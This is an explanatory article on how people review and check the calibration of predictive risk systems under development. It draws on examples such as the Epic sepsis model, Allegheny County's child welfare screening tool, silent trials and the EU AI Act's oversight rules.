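# Human review and calibration checks for AI risk forecasting systems under development

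## What does a predictive risk system produce, and what can a person check?

A predictive risk system is software that gives each case a probability or score for a harmful event that may happen in the future or may already have happened unnoticed. Hospitals use these systems to estimate which patients will deteriorate, child welfare agencies use them to estimate which children a court will remove from home, and benefit offices use them to estimate which claims are fraudulent. The probability that a system assigns to a case is its risk forecast. In human review, a person checks an individual output before or after someone acts on it. This is common while a system is under development.

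A reviewer looks at one case at a time. Because a risk forecast is a probability, even careful review of a single case cannot show whether the system's forecasts match what happens. That requires comparing them with outcomes across many cases.

### What the number means

The CRASH tool estimates how patients will fare after a traumatic brain injury. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows its forecast for a hypothetical 54-year-old, a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Most tools leave out this interval, which reflects the limited sample of patients the developers used to build the model. Another sample of the same size would have produced a somewhat different model and a different risk estimate.

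The 59% does not show what will happen to this patient. Riley and colleagues suggest that a doctor whose patient has a 30% risk of dying within five years say that the model predicts 30 deaths among 100 people with the same characteristics. Nobody knows whether the patient will be among the 30. If the patient is alive after five years, that would not prove a forecast of 10%, 30% or 50% wrong. A person can find out which forecast is more accurate only by counting deaths among many such patients.

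A person can judge whether a forecast is high or low only by comparing it with the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the event happens. A forecast of 10% is high if the base rate is 1% and low if it is 40%.

A reviewer also needs to know which event the number refers to. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when deciding whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. According to the department's fuller account (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), the developers trained the model to predict whether a judge would order the child's removal from home within two years of the report. These events differ because a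 child can be harmed without any court order, and a court can remove a child whom a better-informed judge would have left at home. The tool also displays a score from 1 to 20 instead of a probability, so a screener who reads "17" has no frequency to compare with observed outcomes.

### From a probability to an action

Staff act on cases at or above a set threshold, for example by treating, investigating or withholding a payment, and leave the rest alone. A missed event (false negative) is a case below the threshold in which the event happens. A needless action (false positive) is a case at or above the threshold in which the event would not have happened anyway. Allegheny County's aims for its tool include reducing both errors, so that staff miss fewer signs of future maltreatment and send fewer investigators into homes where maltreatment is unlikely.

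Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work through the trade with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. In their data 41% of the patients had cancer. For 1,000 such patients, their error rates come to roughly these counts:

| Threshold | Missed cancers (of 410) | Needless interventions (of 590) |
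|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 |
| 20% | 29 | 118 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 |

The threshold of 31% produces the fewest errors in total, and software can find it automatically. It is still a poor choice here, because a plain count of errors treats a missed cancer and an unneeded operation as equally bad. Wynants and colleagues put illustrative costs on each outcome, as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness: 95 when doctors miss a cancer, 15 when they find and treat it, 5 when they operate on a benign tumour, and 0 when they rightly leave one alone. Intervening on a real cancer therefore gains 80, and intervening on a benign tumour loses 5. For a patient whose probability of cancer is p, intervention pays when p × 80 is at least (1 − p) × 5. The two sides balance at

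threshold = harm of a needless action ÷ (harm of a needless action + benefit of a needed one) = 5 ÷ (5 + 80) ≈ 6%.

This calculation depends on the consequences of acting, not on the model, so doctors can use the same forecast with one threshold for a scan and a much higher one for surgery. A hospital with long waiting lists also has reason to set its threshold higher than a hospital without them. A model's sensitivity (the share of events that it catches) therefore varies with the threshold chosen. ADNEX's sensitivity is 98% at the lowest threshold in the table and 76% at the highest.

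Few organisations have good figures for the costs, and staff time also affects the choice of threshold. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a hospital programme in which developers show the clinical team, for several thresholds, how many alerts each would generate, what share of the alerts would be correct and what share of the events they would catch. The clinicians then choose a threshold they find acceptable.

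Small differences in the forecast can change the decision when the risk is close to the threshold. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 5% or more. The fitted equation puts his risk at 5.1%, but averaging over the uncertainty in the model lowers it to 4.7%, which changes the recommendation to no biopsy.

### Ranking well and being right

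The threshold formula works only if the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the event occurs. For example, about 6 in 100 patients with a forecast of 6% should have cancer. Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is the ability to rank cases that have the event above those that do not. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, which *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* defines as the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

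Suppose a system forecasts a 60% risk of deterioration for each of five patients who go on to deteriorate, and 40% for each of five who stay well. The ranking is perfect, with an AUC of 1, but every probability is wrong, since all of the patients at 60% deteriorated and none of those at 40% did. Whether this error does any harm depends on the risk threshold for treatment. If the threshold is 50%, staff treat only the five patients who would deteriorate. If it is 30%, which is sensible when a missed deterioration is much worse than a wasted visit, they treat all ten, as they could have done without the forecasts.

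A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, a seminar on forecasting tournaments, describes a forecaster who only answers .6 or .4, and whose predicted events happen 60% and 40% of the time. Tetlock calls this forecaster "not very interesting" because the answers barely distinguish events that will happen from events that won't. A more extreme system would give every case the base rate, which would be right on average but wouldn't help anyone choose whom to treat.

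Two models can rank people by risk almost equally well even when one is poorly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The AUCs were nearly identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated while Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206. Anyone who chose between the models on AUC alone would pick Framingham, which selects almost twice as many men.

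Studies report discrimination far more often than calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, finds that calibration is missing especially often for machine learning models, including some that their developers claim to have validated on outside data.

*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared five models for deep vein thrombosis. Their AUCs all fell between 0.81 and 0.84, yet they gave the same individuals widely varying risks. Poor calibration accounted for part of the spread, as one model overestimated risk in parts of the range and another underestimated it. A doctor who saw only one model's estimate could not have told from examining the patient that four models with similar AUCs had produced different estimates.

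### Where a person can enter

In a single case, a reviewer can still check whether the record belongs to the right person, whether any input is missing or out of date, and whether the system lacks relevant information. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, gives the example of a welfare claim in which income records conflict with the declared income, or in which the claimant suffers hardship that no document shows. The reviewer can also check whether the action is right for this person, since it may be wrong even if the forecast is sound. A person can make these checks at four points.

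A person can review every output before it is used. In Allegheny County, a call screener generates a score for each eligible report, and a person decides whether to investigate. The default is "investigate" for scores of 18 to 20 if a child under 16 lives in the household, and "do not investigate" for scores of 1 to 12 if all the children are seven or older. Supervisors can override either default, and the county reports that they do so regularly. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats the period before an output takes effect as the most consequential for oversight, since a person can still prevent the harm. This kind of review requires attention to every case, and the county's intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day.

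The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a fraud model on requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to the legal magazine Counsel, the model gives each claimant a risk score, and staff review the claims above a threshold. DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, adds that the employee who handles a referral does not receive the score or learn that a model generated the referral. This removes one reason to defer to the model, but it also means that the employee investigates the claim without being able to assess the forecast.

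Reviewing only the requests above a risk threshold limits the work for staff at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The department made 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, according to its fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests after a review, the department's top official told MPs in a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. These reviews cannot show how much fraud there was among the requests below the threshold.

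An organisation can also use deferral, which means sending a person the cases in which the system's output is least certain. EDPS warns against assuming that this will happen automatically, because a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed unless its developers have built in an explicit rule for handing the case over.

In a **later audit of a sample**, a person reviews some of the records after the output has taken effect. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests a fixed sampling rate, such as 10% of the logs, and a sample that includes both positive and negative outcomes. The negative outcomes matter most for finding missed events, because nobody had a reason to look at those cases. An audit usually comes too late to help the people whose cases are reviewed, so its value lies in what reviewers learn for future cases.

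In a **silent trial**, the system runs on live cases while the people who decide cannot see its outputs. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list other names for it, including "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation", and say it can be used to choose thresholds. Because the outputs influence nobody, a wrong forecast does no harm, and developers can compare forecasts with what happened under ordinary care. They also learn whether the inputs arrive on time and how many alerts the staff would face. They do not learn how staff would respond to the alerts. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out that this requires showing clinicians the output and studying what changes.

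The value of a silent trial depends on the outcomes its organisers collect. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported AUC or similar technical figures. Far fewer reported verifying the outputs against the clinical facts on site, and those that did varied greatly in how thoroughly they did so. There is still no agreed standard, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which announced the review's findings, called the lack of guidance concerning.

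### The growth phase

All four arrangements are most useful in the growth phase, when a system's model, data or users are still changing and few outcomes have been recorded. A system can still be in this phase after years of use. Allegheny County began using its tool in August 2016. The first version predicted two events, a new referral and a removal from home. The county later stopped predicting new referrals, because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. It has also revised the policies that link scores to default decisions. Outcomes recorded before such changes come from a somewhat different system.

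New outcomes also accumulate slowly. A two-year forecast takes two years to check, and a ten-year cardiovascular forecast takes ten. The EDPS checklist asks organisations to re-evaluate their oversight whenever they update a system, because a change in its logic can make reviewers' earlier training obsolete.

### A hospital example

The running example is an invented hospital. Its predictive risk system, still under development, forecasts whether a patient will deteriorate. The system has issued forecasts for 10,000 patients, each at one of four risk levels, and the hospital knows what happened to every patient.

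| Risk forecast | Patients | Patients who deteriorated | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7,000 | 210 | 3% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| 30% | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| 60% | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 650 | 6.5% (the base rate) |

The forecasts run too low at the bottom and too high at the top.

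## Why do systems under development keep a person in the loop?

The invented hospital knows what happened to 10,000 patients, so it can tell that its highest forecasts are too high. An organisation that has just installed a predictive risk system has no such record. Until it builds that record, it relies on people to stop wrong outputs before they do harm.

Developers have other reasons for human review. They keep changing the model, and the harmful event may be so rare that evidence accumulates slowly. The next version may need labels that only a reviewer can supply. Someone has to answer for each decision, and the law may require oversight. These reasons are separate, so evidence that removes one can leave the others in place. For example, a hospital could prove that its model works on local patients and still need someone to answer for bad decisions.

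### Performance at a new site

Developers usually test a model first on old records from the same source as the training data. A model that does well on those records can perform far worse in live use. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes this happening to a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. Most of these infants need only repeated scans, but some have an obstruction that requires surgery. The model estimates which infants have such an obstruction, and accurate estimates could spare many infants invasive tests.

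The model's AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. The team ran it silently on new patients at a Toronto children's hospital from August to December 2020, and the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. The model flagged every kidney in these patients at a threshold the team had set to catch 90% of obstructions.

The team identified three differences between the old cases and the new ones. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61. A larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42%, up from 36%). The model's training images were JPEG files, while the new images were PNG files.

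The team then tested these explanations. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. Applying the original cropping and normalisation to the new images did not fix the problem either. When the team also saved the images as JPEGs before the model read them, the AUC rose to 0.85. The patients had changed, but the file format accounted for nearly all of the recovery.

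The figure of 0.85 comes from the same cases the team had used to find the fault, so it is not an independent test. To get one, the team retrained the model on the old and new data together and ran a second silent trial on 202 more patients, where the AUC was 0.91. Only 28 of those patients had an obstruction. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys but wrongly flagged 46% of the others, so a surgeon could not have acted on its output alone.

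A doctor reviewing the outputs during the first trial would soon have noticed that the model flagged everyone, but examining one infant's scan would not have shown that the file format was the cause.

A drop this large is unusual, but smaller ones are common. Van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 14 groups of algorithms that predict deterioration in adult hospital patients. Four of them had published results from both old records and a silent trial, and all four did worse on at least one measure of performance in the silent trial. The AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.75 at one American site and from 0.92 to 0.89 at an Australian one.

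The same review found that running both a silent trial and a small pilot before wider use was associated with lower mortality. This is weak evidence that the trials themselves saved lives. Only four groups reported a fall in hospital mortality, and the fall was statistically significant in just one. Hospitals that test carefully may also provide better care in other ways.

A good silent trial at the site where staff will use the system can remove this reason for review, but it must use the live data feed, the threshold staff will apply and verified outcomes. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Nature Health, 2026) selected 75 trials from 891 records, and many of them do not meet these requirements. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, said in Adelaide University's announcement that some trials concentrated on measures with no clinical use.

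The review is part of Project CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, which is writing the guidance that silent trials still lack. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, also worked on the kidney study. She wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic Systems' sepsis model before outside researchers had published an adequate test of it. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, released the first version in 2018. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves survival.

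A University of Michigan team tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's own health system and reported an AUC of 0.63 in 2021. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who developed sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew, because the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

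Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions of the outcome. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise to show whether and when a patient had become septic. One of them said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it answered a different question from the one doctors face at the bedside.

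Tests elsewhere gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs for the first version ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital could not have learned from another hospital's results how the model would perform on its own wards.

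In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which uses a different kind of model and can be tuned by each hospital on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four American health systems. All four had switched their live alerts to the new version and kept the old one running silently, which let the researchers compare both on the same patients. The new version performed better in all four systems, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

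The researchers also worked out the score at which each health system would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
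| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A patient with a score of 20 would be above the threshold in Michigan and well below the one at Emory, so a vendor can't supply one threshold for every customer. Even with a local threshold, about three-quarters or more of the flagged patients did not have sepsis.

The table also overstates how well the model performs. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic before then. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan. If those cases were counted as missed, the model would catch about 42% of all sepsis cases there instead of 60%.

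Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, tested the second version silently before deciding whether to use it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 0.89 over 198,494 hospital visits and stays, but describe the calibration as relatively poor. The scores run from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Even at the highest scores, fewer than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

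Dutta and colleagues also warn that good statistical performance in a silent trial does not show that patients will benefit. A good result gives the hospital grounds to begin a study in which staff see the alerts and people still check them.

Many hospitals have not moved to the better version. According to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues, 95 healthcare organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

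### Changing models and rare events

A test result applies only to the version that researchers tested. Epic's second version performed much better than the first, but an update can also make a model worse. With local tuning, two hospitals that both use "version 2" have different models, so a result from one may not apply to the other.

An organisation can freeze a version while it gathers evidence, and run any replacement silently alongside the old version before switching. Dutta and colleagues kept the model unchanged throughout their trial, checked its performance every week, and found no drift between March and August 2024. Silent testing is harder once staff depend on a system. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts to care for patients.

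Little published evidence shows how well organisations monitor a model after they start using it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies or reports that evaluated clinical AI after development, and few of them involved direct monitoring of live systems. The evidence came mostly from high-income countries and leaned towards radiology. The review did not systematically search for unpublished or vendor reports, so hospitals may monitor more than the published evidence shows. Still, a hospital that wants to stop checking outputs has few published examples to follow.

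Rare events also make a model hard to check, even when nobody changes it. Half of the silent trials that van der Vegt and colleagues reviewed lasted three and a half months or less. In one of them, a test of a model that predicts death in hospital, 84 patients died, or 1.6% of the total. Those deaths are enough to estimate roughly how well the model ranks patients, but once researchers divide them among several levels of risk, and then among wards or age groups, each group has only a handful.

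Reviewers can catch some errors while a system is under development, but they cannot make up for missing outcomes. The shortage of outcomes remains a reason to keep a person in the loop until enough events have occurred, however many cases that takes. Pooling data from several hospitals is quicker than waiting, but Epic's model behaved differently at each site. A pooled result can therefore support the claim that a model works on average while leaving a hospital unsure about its own patients.

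### Labels and responsibility

To train or test a model, developers need labels, which record whether the event it predicts happened in each past case. Some labels are easy to obtain, because hospitals record which patients died and courts record which children they removed from home. For sepsis or fraud, somebody has to decide whether the event happened.

The choice of definition can change the results a great deal. Dutta and colleagues compared the same model's scores with three standard definitions of sepsis:

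| Definition | Main use | Patients with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |

Software can apply any of these definitions to millions of records, but its labels do not always match the judgment of a doctor who reads the full record. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their labels. Their software counted a patient as septic only if staff had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so it missed patients whose sepsis went untreated, for whom a warning would have been most valuable.

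Human reviewers can supply better labels, and a system under development may need many of them. It needs fewer once the organisation has cheaper automatic labels it can trust. To check those labels, reviewers can label a random sample of cases, including ones the system did not flag, and compare the results. Dutta and colleagues did this on a small scale by reading 35 randomly chosen patient records. If the two sets of labels agree closely, reviewers can label occasional samples instead of every case.

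Performance data cannot establish who is accountable for a decision. Even a perfectly calibrated system leads to missed events and needless actions, and a parent under investigation or a claimant left without money may reasonably want to know who decided. They can ask a reviewer, if that person understood the case and had the power to decide differently, but a reviewer who had neither only gives the organisation someone to blame.

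The person accountable for a system does not have to check every output. An organisation can make a named manager responsible for choosing the threshold and the version and for deciding when to switch the system off, and it can give people a way to have their cases reconsidered. This may be enough for minor or easily reversible actions. It is a poor substitute for checking each output when an action is hard to undo, because an appeal comes after the harm.

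### What the rules require

Any legal duty of oversight still applies, no matter how accurate a system proves in testing. In many cases, however, the duty does not require a person to check every output.

In the European Union, the main provision on human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The Commission's summary adds that these people must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware of the danger of relying on it too much. Oversight should be proportional to the risk.

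For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border control. For other high-risk systems, it does not specify whether a person reviews each output, a selection of outputs or the system's overall behaviour.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities needed to apply the rules.

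The regulation left Article 14 unchanged, but two of its other provisions affect who must comply. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission can limit specific duties, including human oversight, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The regulation also clarifies a grace period for systems on the market before the new dates. Such a system can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements until its developer significantly changes its design. Developers of systems in their growth phase may not benefit from this for long, since they are still making changes.

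EU data protection law already requires human oversight of some automated decisions, so the postponement does not leave organisations free to remove people altogether.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates some clinical software as medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets several conditions. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. This gives developers a reason to show their model's reasoning, but it does not require doctors to check each output. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, such as the kidney model.

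In April 2026, three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks generally validate a model before first using it, including by comparing its outputs with real outcomes. If an urgent business need forces a bank to start earlier, the bank should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also recommends naming the people responsible at each stage and having independent experts challenge the model.

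The guidance does not ask for human review of individual outputs. It is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing.

### The case against review

Review takes time, and some warnings are useful only briefly. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour of delay in treating sepsis with a 4% increase in mortality. In the test by Wong and colleagues, half of the correct warnings at Emory came less than two hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A two-hour wait for review would have held those warnings until after the patient met the criteria. A silent trial has a similar drawback on a larger scale, because for months nobody acts on any of the warnings, including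 the correct ones.

How much delay matters depends on whether the warnings are accurate, which a new site does not yet know. If the Toronto hospital had skipped its silent trial to avoid delay, surgeons would have received a model that flagged every kidney. Delay is a much stronger argument against human review once a model has done well on local patients, and it is strongest when warnings leave little time to act and the first response is harmless. In those cases, the check can be part of the response. Wong and colleagues suggest that a nurse could screen flagged patients at the bedside, which takes little time and also gets someone to the patient.

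Review may also make people feel safer than they are. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people come to trust an accurate system and then become less likely to notice its failures. If that is right, supervision gets harder as the system improves. El Arab and colleagues found signs of the same tendency, known as automation bias, in their review of clinical AI. Managers may also accept a weaker model or a riskier use because they believe a person will catch the mistakes.

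This objection depends on how many errors reviewers catch, which varies with the task and how the organisation sets up the review. Regulators also find this difficult to judge from outside. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective, or for when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough. A hospital whose procedures require a nurse to review every alert still has to record how often nurses overrule the system, and what then happens to those patients, to find out whether the reviews do any good.

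## How is the calibration of a risk forecast measured?

Calibration, the match between forecasts and observed frequencies, has a formal definition. For every probability p that the system gives out,

P(event | forecast = p) = p

The left side is the share of cases with forecast p in which the event happens. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes the same condition as a comparison between real and simulated outcomes. Suppose someone replaces each patient's real outcome with the toss of a weighted coin, so that a patient with a 30% forecast "deteriorates" 30% of the time. If the forecasts are calibrated, nobody who sees only the forecasts and outcomes can tell the coin tosses from the real results.

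Calibration does not determine a single correct probability for each case. One calibrated forecaster can put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and another at 30%, because each figure is the share of days with rain in a different set of days.

The invented hospital's forecasts miss the condition at three of their four levels:

| Risk forecast | Patients | Expected to deteriorate | Did deteriorate | Observed frequency | Error in the forecast |
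|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7,000 | 140 | 210 | 3% | 1 point too low |
| 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 10% | none |
| 30% | 800 | 240 | 160 | 20% | 10 points too high |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 | 40% | 20 points too high |
| All | 10,000 | 700 | 650 | 6.5% | 0.5 points too high |

### Four levels of calibration

No real system meets the condition exactly, so statisticians distinguish several degrees of it. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, set out four levels. A model that reaches one level also meets the levels above it in this table:

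| Level | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average forecast equals the base rate |
| Weak | The forecasts are also neither too extreme nor too timid on average |
| Moderate | Among cases with the same forecast, the event happens at that rate |
| Strong | The forecast matches the observed frequency for every combination of the model's inputs |

Mean calibration is easy to achieve, since a system that gives every patient the base rate has it. Weak calibration is also easy to achieve on the data used to build the model, because a logistic regression fitted by the standard method always has it there, even if the developers left out something important. In one simulation, Van Calster and colleagues built a model on 10,000 patients and deliberately ignored a strong interaction, in which the effect of one predictor depended on the value of another. The model was weakly calibrated, but a more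 flexible check showed that its forecasts were wrong.

Moderate calibration is what most people mean by "calibration", and it matches the formal definition above. It is the usual aim because, as the 2016 paper proves, acting on a moderately calibrated model is on average at least as good as either treating everyone or treating nobody. If staff treat at a threshold of 30%, the point at which the benefits of treatment start to outweigh its harms, then at least 30% of the patients in every treated group would deteriorate, and fewer than 30% in every untreated group would.

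The invented hospital has no such protection. By the threshold formula, a hospital that treats at 30% has judged that a needless treatment does 3/7 as much harm as a needed one does good. Its staff would treat 1,000 patients, of whom 240 deteriorate and 760 do not. The 760 needless treatments do as much harm as 326 needed ones do good, so the hospital would do better to treat nobody. Statisticians express this as the net benefit:

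net benefit = (needed treatments − needless treatments × t ÷ (1 − t)) ÷ all patients

where t is the threshold. Here it is (240 − 326) ÷ 10,000, or about −0.009, while treating nobody scores 0. At a threshold of 10%, the same forecasts are useful. Staff would treat 440 patients who deteriorate and 2,560 who do not, and each needless treatment now counts for only a ninth of a needed one, so the net benefit is about +0.016.

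Strong calibration would be better still, because a patient's forecast would then be accurate for people with exactly their characteristics. With moderate calibration, a forecast of 70% is right on average for the patients who receive it, but some groups of them may have a much higher or lower risk. In the 2016 simulations, the strongly calibrated model also led to better decisions than the moderately calibrated one.

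Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration utopian for four reasons. The model's mathematical form would have to be correct, and a correct form may not exist. The usual fitting methods give unbiased estimates only as the sample grows without limit. Developers would have to capture every nonlinear effect and interaction in the data. The inputs contain measurement errors, which differ from one hospital to another. Developers who aim for strong calibration tend to build overcomplicated models that fit the noise in their data.

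In practice, nobody could check whether forecasts match observed frequencies for every combination of predictor values. A simulated model had four predictors with three values each, which gives 81 combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations contained one person, so their observed frequency could only be 0% or 100%. With 10,000 patients to build the model and 10,000 to test it, the observed frequencies still did not match the forecasts. They matched almost perfectly with 10 million patients for each step. A model with a continuous input such as age has far more than 81 combinations.

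### Totals and curves

A check of mean calibration compares the number of events with the sum of the forecasts, which is the number of events staff should have expected:

observed-to-expected ratio = 650 ÷ 700 = 0.93

If the ratio of observed to forecast events is below 1, the forecasts are too high on average, and if it is above 1, they are too low. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports a ratio of 1.23 for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, in 894 women whose data the developers had not used, which means that doctors found 23% more cancers than the forecasts implied.

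The hospital's ratio of 0.93 is close to 1 because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The system forecast 70 too few deteriorations in the lowest group and 120 too many in the two highest groups.

A reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot, shows where the errors are. It plots the forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis, with a diagonal line marking perfect agreement. The hospital's points lie at (2%, 3%), (10%, 10%), (30%, 20%) and (60%, 40%). A line through them starts just above the diagonal, meets it at 10% and then falls increasingly far below it.

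Most systems can issue any forecast between 0% and 100%, unlike the hospital's, which issues only four. Few cases then share the same forecast, so analysts group them, usually into five or ten groups of equal size. In the hospital's data, the top tenth would be the 1,000 patients with forecasts of 30% or 60%. Their average forecast is 36% and 24% of them deteriorated, so the diagram would show a 12-point error and hide the 20-point error for patients with forecasts of 60%.

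Analysts can avoid fixed groups by drawing a smoothed curve with a method such as local regression (loess) or splines. The curve estimates how often the event occurs at each forecast value, based on cases with similar forecasts. Its shape still depends on how heavily the analyst smooths, and a curve drawn from few events can fall far from the diagonal by chance, so a useful plot includes a confidence band. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 paper also puts a histogram of the forecasts along the bottom of the plot to show whether a bend in the curve affects many patients or almost none.

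### Calibration intercept and slope

Weak calibration comes down to two numbers from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the forecasts. The regression uses log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). This is zero when p is 50%, negative below that and positive above it. The analyst fits

logit(observed probability) = a + b × logit(forecast)

Calibrated forecasts give a = 0 and b = 1. For the hospital, the slope b is about 0.70 and the intercept a is about −0.72. The fitted equation converts forecasts of 2%, 10%, 30% and 60% into 3.1%, 9.4%, 21% and 39%, which are close to the observed rates.

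A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, so high risks are overestimated and low risks underestimated, while a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The most common cause of a low slope is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in a small sample. In the 2016 simulations, a model built on 100 patients had a slope of 0.80 when the researchers tested it on 10,000 others, even though its mathematical form was correct.

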